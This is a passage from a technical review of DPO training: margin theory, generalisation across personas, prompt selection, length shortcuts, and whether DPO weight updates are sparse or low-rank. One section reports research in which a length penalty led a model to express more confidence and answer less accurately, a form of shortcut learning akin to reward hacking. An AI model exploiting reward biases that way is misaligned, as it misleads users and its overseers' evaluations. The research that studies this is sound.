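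The first step of gradient descent follows this average, and the direction never changes afterwards, whereas in the ten-pair example it turned slowly towards its limit. All the pairs have equal margins throughout training, so they keep equal gradient factors, and by symmetry the maximum-margin direction is also the average. All 1,000 pairs are support pairs, so one dominant direction doesn't imply that a few support pairs determine the solution. It doesn't imply low rank either, because $c$ is a direction in the space of all the weights, and a step along it could make a full-rank change to every weight matrix.

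In real data, the preferred response rarely has the trait in every pair. If the dispreferred response has it instead, the pair's features contain $-c$ rather than $c$. The table shows how such pairs affect the trait's share of the update's squared length. The last column gives the limiting margin of a new pair whose preferred response has the trait and whose other features are unfamiliar. The update is scaled so that the smallest training margin is 1.

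| Pairs in which the preferred response has the trait | Share of first step | Share in the limit | Margin of new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 99% | 0.99 |
| 99% | 99% | 18% | 0.97 |
| 60% | 82% | 0.04% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

When 1% of the pairs are exceptions, the limiting update memorises the ten exceptional pairs through their individual features, which account for most of the update's length. The model still ranks new pairs by the trait, so it ranks a new exception wrongly, with a margin of −0.97.

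A small imbalance matters more at the start of training when the dataset is larger. With 170,000 pairs and a split of 52% to 48%, the trait still accounts for 97% of the first step. These percentages are only illustrative, because the features of real pairs overlap. But one would expect a large dataset with a slight, consistent tendency to produce a dominant direction, so attributing that direction to the optimiser requires a comparison, such as a run on shuffled pairs.

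### Learning several values at once

The maximum-margin theorem describes infinite training. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, instead study the early part of a run, and ask when a model that has learned its training pairs will also rank new ones correctly. Their main analysis trains only the output matrix $W$, on responses of one token, and keeps the final activation $g(x)$ for each prompt fixed. The linearised model is then exact. If $z_i$ is the vector with 1 for the preferred token, −1 for the dispreferred token and 0 elsewhere, the pair margin is $m_i = \beta\, z_i^\top \Delta W\, g(x_i)$, and under gradient flow with $N$ pairs it grows at a rate proportional to

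$$\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \sigma(-m_j)\,(z_i \cdot z_j)\,\big(g(x_i)\cdot g(x_j)\big).$$

Two pairs raise each other's margins if they have the same preferred token and their prompts have similar activations, or if their preferences and their prompts' activations are both opposite. The same equation gives the margin of a pair outside the training set, and Im and Li use this to bound the error on new pairs.

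The experiments use a dataset of personas. Each persona, such as "risk-averse", comes with 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. The prompt asks whether the model would say the statement, and the preferred answer is Yes if the statement fits the persona and No if it doesn't. When only $W$ is trained, this format alone determines the rank of the update. Every pair feature is, up to sign, the difference between the Yes and No vectors multiplied by an activation, so any weighted sum of the features has rank one, however many personas the data include.

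The extended version in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2025) focuses on the number of values, $K$. It assumes that each activation is a component shared by all prompts, plus or minus a component specific to one value, plus Gaussian noise. It also assumes that the components for different values are orthogonal, or nearly orthogonal in a further version of the theorem. To check this, Im and Li compared Llama-3.1-8B's activations for ten personas. The activations were very similar across personas, but after subtracting the shared component, the average similarity was close to zero.

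Suppose there are $Q$ training examples on each side of each value. Under these assumptions and some conditions on the noise, with high probability there is a time at which every training margin lies between 0.03 and $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, and the error on new pairs is at most

$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q/45}.$$

The gradient factors at that time are between 0.49 and 0.25, so all pairs still contribute substantially, unlike in the maximum-margin limit. Because the margins are capped, training up to this point can't reverse the model's ranking of a pair if the reference model gives the dispreferred response more than $3^{1/\beta}$ times the probability of the preferred one. That threshold is 9 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 59,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

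For ten values, the bound guarantees an error below 5% once $Q$, the number of examples per value, reaches about 880. For a hundred values, the same guarantee requires about 995. The required $Q$ grows only logarithmically with the number of values $K$, so the total number of examples grows slightly faster than $K$, as does the computation needed to train on them. The training time needed to reach a given margin is proportional to $K$, because each value supplies only $1/K$ of the average gradient.

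Im and Li also fine-tuned whole models on different numbers of personas, with 90% of the statements for training and the rest for testing.

| Personas | Mistral-7B: test error | Mistral-7B: training margin | Qwen3-8B: test error | Qwen3-8B: training margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 1.99 | 0.0% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.87 | 2.7% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 1.85 | 9.8% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 5.6% | 1.73 | 18.3% | 0.23 |

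The error rises roughly linearly with the number of personas, and the same pattern holds for Llama-3.1-8B. The margins also grow more slowly, which agrees with the theory. However, some of the extra error may come from less complete training, especially for Qwen, whose margin with eight personas is about a third of its margin with one. Each row also uses a different selection of personas, and some may be harder to learn than others.

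The experiments don't test the bound. With 450 examples on each side of a single persona, the bound is about 18, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem also allows each value to share an answer token with at most four others, but all the personas share Yes and No. The logarithmic law for the number of examples is therefore a theoretical result, and the experiments support the simpler claim that a fixed amount of DPO training works less well on more varied preferences. Im and Li assume throughout that new pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs. For longer responses, they derive the equations of motion but no guarantee.

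### Which responses give a strong signal

Some prompts contribute little to the gradient. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, define a prompt's preference variance as

$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \mathrm{Var}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\big],$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent samples from the model. If someone asks the model whether it is an AI assistant, nearly all its answers will be equally good, so every preference probability is close to 0.5 and the variance is close to zero. A request for help with hacking might produce both refusals and instructions, which gives a high variance. Guo and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gradient for a prompt that is proportional to the cube root of its variance. The cube root makes the bound fall slowly: a prompt with a thousandth of the variance could still have a tenth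 of the gradient.

Their first theorem uses the reward implied by the model in training, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. As stated, it can't hold at the start of DPO, because all the implied rewards are then zero and so is their variance, yet informative labels still produce a gradient. A second theorem uses a separate, fixed reward model and adds several error terms, one of which is twice the largest difference between the two kinds of reward. Early in training this term can be as large as the reward model's scores, and the bound then permits a large gradient even for a prompt with low variance.

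The experiments support the method better than the theorems do. Guo and colleagues trained on four preference datasets and found that high-variance prompts gave better results on two chat benchmarks than random or low-variance prompts. This advantage held even when they selected the prompts using a reward model with only 1 billion weights. In a separate test with UltraFeedback's original annotations, the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than the full dataset. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) makes a similar argument about individual pairs, that DPO converges faster if the two responses differ widely and consistently in both reward and probability under the current model.

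Selecting for a strong signal also changes what the model learns. If the reward model favours long answers, prompts whose answers vary in length will tend to have high reward variance, so the selected data may favour long answers more than the original data did.

The frequency of a response matters as well as its quality. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the effect of one gradient step on the implied reward of a response $y$. To first order, the change is proportional to

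$$\big(P_{\text{true}}(y) - P_{\text{model}}(y)\big)\, p(y),$$

where $P_{\text{true}}$ is the share of its comparisons that the response wins, $P_{\text{model}}$ is the share that the current model predicts, and $p(y)$ is how often the response appears in the data. The model starts by predicting 50% for every response. A response that appears once and wins 90% of the time gets a push of 0.4 in these units. One that wins only 60% of the time but appears eight times as often gets 0.8. A response that never appears gets no push at all, which is why Kim and colleagues recommend including more high-quality responses and sampling new ones from the model as it improves.

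This formula ignores how training on one response affects another. Kim and colleagues tested a single pair and found that the preferred response gained probability, but so did another response with a similar meaning. When they trained on many pairs at once, many preferred responses lost probability, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. In a real model, the frequency of traits therefore matters as well as the frequency of individual responses. A trait that makes a response only slightly more likely to win, but appears in nearly every comparison, can have more influence than one that is decisive but rare.

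### Length as a shortcut

The loss contains no information about which trait the labellers cared about. Suppose the preferred response in every training pair is longer, more confident and more accurate. The pair feature is (3, 2, 1) along these three traits because length is the easiest for the model to change and accuracy the hardest. The smallest-norm update that gives a margin of 1 is (3, 2, 1)/14. Length supplies 64% of the margin and accuracy 7%. If the better response in a new pair is more accurate but shorter, with the feature (−3, 0, 1), its margin is −0.57 and the model ranks the pair wrongly. An update that changed only accuracy would also fit the training data, but its norm would be 3.7 times as large.

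Response length is the best-studied example of such a shortcut in DPO. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets whose preferred responses are only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogue data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summarisation data. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. On the dialogue task, most of the increase came in the first tenth of the first epoch, which fits the idea that early gradients favour traits that are common and easy to learn. The win rate against the dataset's preferred answers also peaked then, but the model's answers kept getting longer.

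A test on held-out pairs would probably have missed the link between length and the model's implied reward. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between the two on responses from the dataset, but on the model's own answers, length explained 30–46% of the variance in that reward. The dataset contains few answers as long as the model's own, so it provides little information about how the model scores answers of that length.

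They then subtracted a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward. In the DPO loss, this adds $\alpha(|y^+| - |y^-|)$ to each pair margin, where $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair starts with a gradient factor of 0.27 instead of 0.5 if its preferred response is 100 tokens longer, and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Answers stayed much closer to their original length. At equal average length, the penalised models had higher win rates than ordinary DPO with a larger $\beta$, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summarisation. The comparison at equal length is more informative because the judge was GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers.

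The penalty is a fixed offset to the margin, which normally does not change the limiting direction in the linearised model. On separable data, its effect therefore depends on training stopping early, and a much longer run could gradually undo it.

The preference data may not be the only cause of long outputs. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimisation is also sensitive to length. One reason to expect this is that a longer response usually contributes more terms to the gradient. The paper's modified loss reduced output length by 10–40% while improving performance. If the loss contributes to the problem, balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses win equally often may not remove it, because the responses within each pair still differ in length. Matching the lengths within each pair would be a stricter control.

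### When one shortcut replaces another

Removing the effect of length doesn't guarantee that the model learns accuracy instead. In the example with three traits, suppose we add an equal number of pairs with the feature (−3, 2, 1), in which the better response is shorter. Length then cancels out from the first step, and the shortest update becomes (0, 2, 1)/5. The confidence component rises from 0.14 to 0.4. For a new pair of equal length in which the better response is more accurate but less confident, the margin falls from −0.21 to −0.6.

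Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar effect in a language model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, with and without a length penalty. The penalty made the answers shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. The experiment used four random seeds per setting, but only one language model and one reward model. The paper extends its theory to DPO's implied rewards, but the experiment didn't use DPO, so the effect would still need to be tested there.

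Lamparth and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can go undetected in ordinary evaluations. A correction can remove a bias, shift it to another trait or overcorrect, and all three outcomes can produce identical scores on a fixed set of responses, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of each one. The outcomes differ in what the model generates after training. Similarly, Park and colleagues found the correlation with length only on the model's own answers. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with the evidence needed to show that the bias had gone.

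In the linearised model, better data would solve the problem in the limit. If some pairs differed only in accuracy, a model could not fit them by using length or confidence. For example, adding a single pair with the feature (0, 0, 1) to those with (3, 2, 1) changes the maximum-margin direction to (0, 0, 1), which depends on accuracy alone.

A short run needs far more of these pairs. For the model to rank the shorter but more accurate response correctly after the first step, more than 89% of the training pairs would have to differ only in accuracy. If the better response in the added pairs were also shorter, as in (−3, 2, 1), 45% would be enough, because such pairs push against length. But they do not correct for confidence, and controlled pairs in general work only for the traits that someone has thought to control.

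The persona data show that such control can work. If they included only statements that fit the persona, the preferred answer would always be Yes, and the model could learn to say Yes to everything. With equal numbers of statements that fit and don't fit, the contributions of the component shared by all prompts cancel. When trained on one persona, Mistral and Qwen made no errors on held-out statements, which would be impossible if they always gave the same answer. But the held-out statements came from the same source as the training statements, so some other difference between statements that fit the persona and those that don't, such as their wording, could also have helped.

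A direct test for DPO would be to train one model on ordinary pairs and another on the same number of pairs with matched lengths, then compare the length, confidence and accuracy of the answers they generate. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking any correction on at least two starting models and also measuring sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

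## Whether DPO changes few weights

In some released models, most of the stored weights have the same value before and after DPO. Mukherjee and colleagues found this sparsity across preference training and reinforcement learning, and Sasaki and Sato explain it with maximum-margin theory. Rounding is a simpler possible explanation, because these models store each weight with so little precision that a small change is often lost.

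### Counting unchanged weights

DPO left 81.4% of weights unchanged in Tulu 8B, which was not unusual among the public checkpoints that Mukherjee and colleagues compared. It left 95.2% unchanged in Tulu 70B, whereas SFT left only 6–15% unchanged in the models they checked. After DPO, the unchanged weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers and matrices, except for the normalisation layers, which rescale activations and whose weights hardly changed.

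Their tolerance of $10^{-5}$ raises these figures somewhat. At $10^{-8}$, the share of unchanged weights falls to 76.0% for Tulu 8B and 87.6% for Tulu 70B. For a 7-billion-weight model trained with KTO, a related preference method, it falls from 96.0% to 71.8%. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) calls a fixed tolerance unreliable because the models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. With a count that allows for this, it still reports 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6–18.8% after SFT. Whatever causes the difference between the stored checkpoints, it is therefore not just an artefact of the fixed tolerance.

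Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the changed weights is enough to match full DPO. They recorded which weights a full DPO run had changed, then repeated the run from the same start with all the other weights frozen. The second model scored slightly higher on average over five benchmarks (41.9% against 40.3%) and had a lower training loss. The two models agreed on 94.0% of their weights to within $10^{-5}$, and on all of them to within $10^{-4}$.

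The agreement between the weights is less striking than it looks, because any weight that the first run left unchanged and the second run froze agrees automatically. If those made up 81.4% of the total, as in the released model, the two runs agreed on about two-thirds of the rest. A tolerance of $10^{-4}$ is also loose for a run with a peak learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, at which a weight needs about 200 Adam steps in the same direction to move that far. The benchmark scores show that training only the changed weights is enough, but Mukherjee and colleagues compared this only with full training, and a random set of the same size might have been enough too.

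### A bound on the number of support pairs

In Sasaki and Sato's explanation, the update in the limit of the linearised model is a weighted sum of the support pairs' features. If there are $k$ support pairs and each feature has at most $s$ non-zero entries, the update changes at most $ks$ weights.

To bound $k$, let $\gamma$ be the smallest pair margin along the maximum-margin direction $u^*$. Every support pair has a margin of exactly $\gamma$ along $u^*$, so adding up their margins gives

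$$k\gamma = \Big\langle u^*, \sum_{i\in SV}\Phi_i \Big\rangle \le \Big\| \sum_{i\in SV}\Phi_i \Big\| \le \sqrt{k\,\lambda_{\max}}.$$

Here $SV$ is the set of support pairs, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between all the pair features. It is large when many features point in similar directions. The first inequality holds because $u^*$ has length 1. Squaring and dividing by $k\gamma^2$ gives

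$$k \le \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\gamma^2}.$$

Sasaki and Sato report a ratio of 14.58 for GPT-2 Small and 11.33 for GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. These ratios would mean at most 14 support pairs for GPT-2 Small and 11 for GPT-2 Medium.

The derivation is correct, but the bound can never be lower than the number of pairs in the dataset. All $n$ pairs have a margin of at least $\gamma$ along $u^*$, so the same steps apply to the whole dataset:

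$$n\gamma \le \Big\langle u^*, \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Phi_i \Big\rangle \le \sqrt{n\,\lambda_{\max}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\gamma^2} \ge n.$$

With 100 pairs, the ratio must be at least 100. This also holds if $\gamma$ is the smallest margin along some other direction, as long as it is positive. Sasaki and Sato used the direction of the actual update after a finite run, so the values they report cannot be valid bounds as defined. They may have divided a matrix by the number of pairs, which would make the ratio 100 times too small. Or the smallest margin may have been negative, since squaring removes the sign.

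The earlier examples satisfy the corrected inequality. For the ten pairs with features (4, 0) and (0, 1), the ratio is 153. For the 1,000 pairs with a shared trait, it is exactly 1,000, and every pair is a support pair.

Sasaki and Sato measured the weight that each preference pair accumulates during training, using 1,000 pairs and four models. If all pairs contributed equally, the top tenth would hold 10% of the total weight. After one epoch, the top tenth held 11–12% in all four models. After three epochs, its share had risen to 52% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 44% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The two GPT-2 models took 1,000 epochs to reach 40% and 44%.

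The contributions therefore become concentrated, but the other nine-tenths of the pairs still account for about half of the total. Many DPO runs, including the retraining experiment described above, stop after one epoch, so each pair contributes to the gradient only once, with a factor below 1. If the average factor is 0.4, the top tenth can supply at most 25% of the total. A small support set is thus unlikely to explain sparse updates after one epoch.

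### Cancellation between responses

The second part of the explanation, that each pair feature is sparse, is an assumption. Sasaki and Sato motivate it by noting that two responses to the same prompt often share tokens, especially at the beginning. The pair feature is the difference between the two responses' gradients, so the contributions of shared tokens cancel. They acknowledge that this source of sparsity may disappear if the responses have nothing in common.

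The cancellation is exact only up to the first token that differs, because every later token has a different context. After that, a single token normally gives nearly every weight in a matrix a non-zero gradient. A long shared opening therefore makes the pair feature smaller without setting most of its entries to zero.

As evidence for the assumption, Sasaki and Sato report that more than 90% of the entries in DPO features are "near zero", compared with 4–20% for SFT. They don't state the threshold for "near zero" or the value of $\beta$, which multiplies the DPO features but not the SFT ones. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO entries are ten times smaller before any cancellation, which puts many more of them below a fixed threshold.

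The last column of the table gives the estimated size of this effect, assuming that $\beta$ is 0.1, that gradient entries follow a normal distribution, and that the two responses have unrelated gradients of equal size, so the gradients don't cancel.

| Model | Near zero, SFT | Near zero, DPO | Expected for DPO without cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.9% | 91.3% | 27% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4.3% | 94.8% | 30% |
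| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 16.4% | 92.5% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 19.7% | 90.9% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 13.6% | 92.1% | 77% |

$\beta$ alone could produce most of the contrast with SFT for the three larger models, but not for GPT-2. This estimate is rough because real gradients probably have more extreme values than a normal distribution. Dividing the DPO features by $\beta$ and setting the threshold relative to each vector's length would give a fairer comparison.

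Even taken at face value, these percentages do not imply a sparse update. In GPT-2 Small, 8.7% of the entries are not near zero. Multiplying this by 14 support pairs gives 122%, so the bound allows every weight to change. The two figures come from different datasets, and the figure of 14 is itself doubtful. If the positions of these entries were unrelated across 14 features, the entries would together cover about 72% of the weights. The theorem also requires entries that are exactly zero, and near-zero entries in the features need not lead to near-zero changes, because Adam moves weights with small gradients almost as far as weights with large ones.

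### Interference between tasks

If DPO updates for different tasks changed different weights, one could add them together without much interference. To test this, Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 on helpfulness comparisons and took the inner product of the update direction with the average feature of a second dataset. A smaller inner product means the first task has less effect on the second, at least in the linearised model. The inner product was 11 to 35 times smaller for DPO than for SFT, but the average DPO feature again includes the factor $\beta$.

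| Second dataset | Model | SFT ÷ DPO, as reported | SFT ÷ DPO, if $\beta=0.1$ is removed | Overlap, SFT | Overlap, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Small | 35 | 3.5 | 54.9% | 18.9% |
| Harmlessness | Medium | 17 | 1.7 | 49.3% | 11.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Small | 11 | 1.1 | 68.4% | 25.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Medium | 23 | 2.3 | 60.5% | 17.7% |

The overlap columns do not depend on $\beta$. They take the largest 1% of entries in each of the two datasets' average features, and give the number of entries in both sets as a percentage of the number in at least one. The overlap is clearly lower for DPO than for SFT, but still more than 20 times the 0.5% expected by chance.

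Sasaki and Sato also merged models directly by adding the updates from two GPT-2 Medium models and scaling the sum by whatever factor worked best on validation data. They then measured how much performance dropped on each task. When they merged helpfulness with harmlessness, performance dropped by 0.027 and 0.026 for DPO, compared with 0.110 and 0.102 for SFT. With UltraFeedback as the second task, the drops were 0.036 and 0.014 for DPO and 0.096 and 0.030 for SFT.

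This is better evidence of low interference, because it needs no threshold and $\beta$ does not rescale the result. It doesn't show that sparsity is the reason, since the DPO updates may have been shorter. A fairer test would merge updates of equal length.

Sparsity has also been a poor explanation for the loss of old abilities during fine-tuning, a similar problem. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared models after SFT and reinforcement learning and found that the sparsity of the update did not consistently match how much a model had forgotten. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting much better.

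### Changes too small to store

A bfloat16 number has two to three significant decimal digits. Between 1/64 and 1/32, neighbouring values are $2^{-13}$ apart, or about 0.00012. A weight of 0.02 must therefore move by more than 0.00006 before it rounds to a different value.

Adam typically moves a weight by at most about the learning rate in each step. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a weight of 0.02 needs about 122 steps in the same direction to reach a new stored value, or roughly 15,000 if the direction of each step is random. At ten times that learning rate, these numbers fall to about 12 and 150. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) lists these two learning rates for Tulu 8B, $5\times10^{-7}$ for its DPO stage and $5\times10^{-6}$ for its SFT stage.

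The effect of rounding depends on how a run stores its weights. Many runs keep a master copy in 32-bit precision and round it to bfloat16 for computation and release. Small changes then accumulate in the master copy even when the rounded copy stays the same, so the sparsity is partly a property of the released file. Other runs update the bfloat16 weights directly, and rounding discards any change that is too small at each step. The sparsity then comes from the training procedure and is a form of implicit regularisation, though it is unrelated to margins or preference pairs.

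Rounding would also explain two details in Mukherjee and colleagues' results. The first is that the normalisation layers barely changed. Their weights are often much larger than those in the matrices, and representable values are further apart around larger weights, so a weight of 0.6 would need about 3,900 steps in the same direction to change. The second is that when they repeated DPO with a different random seed, 60.5% of the weights changed by one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. Both runs start from the same weights, so the changes would overlap somewhat if small weights change most easily.

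### Tests of the rounding explanation

The most direct measurements of rounding come from reinforcement learning. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. They explain that a step changes the stored value of a weight $w$ only if the step is larger than roughly $|w|/256$. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, one can predict from the sizes of the weights alone that 95–98% will stay the same in one step.

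They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit precision throughout. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise describes updates that are nearly dense in 32-bit precision but very sparse in bfloat16. It adopts a theory by Zhu and colleagues that attributes the sparsity to a combination of rounding, small training steps and a tendency of reinforcement learning to avoid the dominant directions of the pretrained matrices.

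Mukherjee and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that updates are sparse when the training responses resemble what the model would already produce. They report that SFT on a model's own selected answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on data they classify as out-of-distribution left only about 7% unchanged in Zephyr-7B (7.7% in their table, 6.8% in their text). But the models' training recipes differed in more than the data.

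Piskorz and colleagues separated the two factors in a distillation experiment, in which a small student model is trained to match the token probabilities of a larger teacher. They varied the learning rate and whether the student or the teacher wrote the training responses. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 85–90% of the weights changed by less than $10^{-6}$, and at $5\times10^{-5}$ only 52–60% did. The source of the responses made much less difference, and in every matched comparison the teacher's responses gave updates at least as sparse as the student's.

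Neither distillation nor SFT uses preference pairs, so cancellation between two responses cannot explain why these updates were sparse. The learning rate doesn't fully explain it either. The two Tulu models used the same rate for DPO, but the larger one had far more unchanged weights. A Mistral-7B model trained with ORPO, a preference method without a reference model, kept 76.9% of its weights unchanged even though its rate of $8\times10^{-6}$ was higher than the rate for Tulu 8B's SFT. The number of steps probably matters too, since small changes can add up. Mukherjee and colleagues' own DPO run on Tulu 8B, which left 63.3% of the weights unchanged, used batches of 32 and so took more steps per epoch than their retraining run with batches of 128.

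Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, tested how rounding affects DPO itself. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with and without a 32-bit master copy of the weights, and looked for the learning rate that gave the lowest final training loss. When they trained all 16 of the model's blocks, the best rate was about $1.7\times10^{-7}$ with the master copy and $5.4\times10^{-6}$ without it, 32 times as high. Without a master copy, rounding discards so many small weight changes that training needs much larger steps.

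They also took gradients from several points in training and calculated what share of weights a single step would change in bfloat16 at different learning rates. The share was roughly proportional to the learning rate until it levelled off. The proportionality follows from the $|w|/256$ rule, because doubling the step doubles the size of the largest weight it can change, and about twice as many weights fall below the new limit.

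The expected improvement in the loss shrank in the same proportion as the share of weights that changed, so a weight whose change survived rounding contributed, on average, about as much as any other. This suggests that rounding removes useful changes along with unimportant ones, and that the surviving weights are not a special subset for learning preferences.

These measurements cover single steps, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared models before and after a whole run. To connect the two, one could run DPO with a 32-bit master copy and count the changed weights both in the master copy and after rounding it to bfloat16. Comparing DPO with SFT at the same learning rate and number of steps would show whether the preference loss itself adds sparsity.

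### Rounding and rank

Rounding also makes it harder to interpret the finding that Tulu 8B's updates had on average 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. If rounding removed all but the diagonal of the earlier 4×4 matrix of ones, its rank would rise from one to four. In a real matrix, whether rounding removes a change depends partly on the size of the starting weight, so the remaining entries form an irregular pattern that is likely to have high rank. The stored update can therefore have nearly full rank even if the update in 32-bit precision was close to low rank.

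A numerical rank also depends on how small a singular value must be to count as zero. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares fine-tuning updates with random noise at several cutoffs. If every singular value above 1% of the largest counts, an SFT update to Qwen2.5-0.5B has 97.3% of the maximum rank and noise has 99.6%. With a 10% cutoff, these figures fall to 78.7% and 96.4%. For SmolLM2-360M, the same change lowers the SFT update's rank from 95.1% to 45.8% of the maximum. Mukherjee and colleagues give neither a cutoff nor a noise baseline, so their 99.8% figure does not rule out an update with most of its size in a few directions.

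## Whether DPO's weight changes have low rank

DPO updates tend to have a few strong directions and many weak ones. Whether the updates count as low-rank depends on the measure. In one small model, the same strong directions appeared when half the preference labels had been swapped at random.

### What limits the rank

As noted earlier, the gradient of a pair margin with respect to a weight matrix $W$ is a sum of rank-one terms, one for each token position $t$:

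$$\nabla_W m = \sum_t \delta_t\, x_t^\top.$$

Here $x_t$ is the matrix's input at that position, and $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the matrix's output. A single batch usually has enough tokens for the update to have full rank, so its effective rank can be low only if the terms point in similar directions.

Even slight alignment between tokens can make one direction dominate the sum. Suppose there are 400 terms, all the $\delta_t$ and $x_t$ have length 1, and 10% of the squared length of each lies along a direction that all tokens share. If the remaining parts are at right angles to each other, the sum has one singular value of 40.9 and 399 of 0.9. The largest singular value accounts for 84% of the sum's squared size, but the effective rank is still 301.

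This example adds all the terms with the same sign. In a preference pair, the terms from the dispreferred response have the opposite sign, so what the two responses share tends to cancel. With 200 tokens in each response, the two largest singular values are only 6.1 each and together hold 19% of the squared size. A strong direction in a DPO update is thus more likely to come from differences between the responses than from what they share. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) surveys results on matrix factorisation, but these do not determine how strong such directions will be, because full DPO training does not factorise its weights.

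### Full DPO updates compared with noise

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* reports the singular values of DPO updates trained without LoRA's cap on rank. The experiment trained the attention and feed-forward matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B for one epoch on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting from an SFT model. It kept the weights in 32-bit precision, and at most about 0.001% of them ended at their starting value. In earlier fine-tuning runs that stored the weights in bfloat16, 77–98% of them had never changed. This difference supports the explanation that rounding makes updates sparse, and it means that rounding did not create the tail of singular values in the 32-bit results.

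The baseline is the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, so it has no learned structure. Besides the effective rank, the paper uses the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. For the earlier matrix with singular values 8, 1 and 1, it is 66/64, or about 1.03. The table gives averages over 168 matrices, and the first four rows are percentages of the maximum possible rank.

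| Measure | DPO | DPO, half the labels swapped | SFT | Pretrained weights | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above 1% of the largest | 96.6% | 96.7% | 97.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Effective rank | 81.0% | 81.1% | 81.6% | 84.6% | 92.8% |
| Directions holding 90% of squared size | 53.6% | 53.7% | 54.1% | 59.0% | 71.6% |
| Stable rank | 5.3% | 5.5% | 9.7% | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Squared size in first direction | 5.8% | 5.7% | 4.2% | 2.2% | 0.6% |

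The DPO update's effective rank is 13% below that of noise, while its stable rank is 88% below, although both are computed from the same singular values. The first direction holds about ten times as much of the squared size as it would in noise, but still less than 6%. The effective rank is 53.6% of the maximum, or about 480 directions in a matrix with 896 rows and columns, so a few directions could not replace this update and keep most of its size.

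The near-full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues found in Tulu 8B is compatible with this pattern, but released checkpoints are hard to interpret. The stored update from the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B has a stable rank of only 1.2% of the maximum, compared with 33.6% for noise. But 39% of its entries are exactly zero, and only 13% of its singular values are larger than simulated rounding errors could produce. The paper therefore draws no conclusion about preference training from this checkpoint.

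Reinforcement learning can produce a similar pattern of singular values. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports one notably large value followed by a long, slowly falling tail that accounts for most of the sum of squares.

### Real labels and swapped labels

The second column of the table comes from a control run on the same pairs, with the preferred and dispreferred responses swapped in a random half of them, which left no consistent preference to learn. The control model ranked 51% of about 190 held-out pairs correctly, compared with 65% for DPO with the real labels and 74% for a second DPO run with a different seed and data sample. Yet the control update had almost the same singular values as the DPO update, and the same overall size.

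The directions were similar too. The paper measured the overlap between the 16 strongest output directions of each matrix's update, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones score 0.02–0.04. The overlap was 0.27 between the DPO run and the control, and 0.28 between the two DPO runs. Learning the preferences therefore had almost no effect on the update's shape or leading directions.

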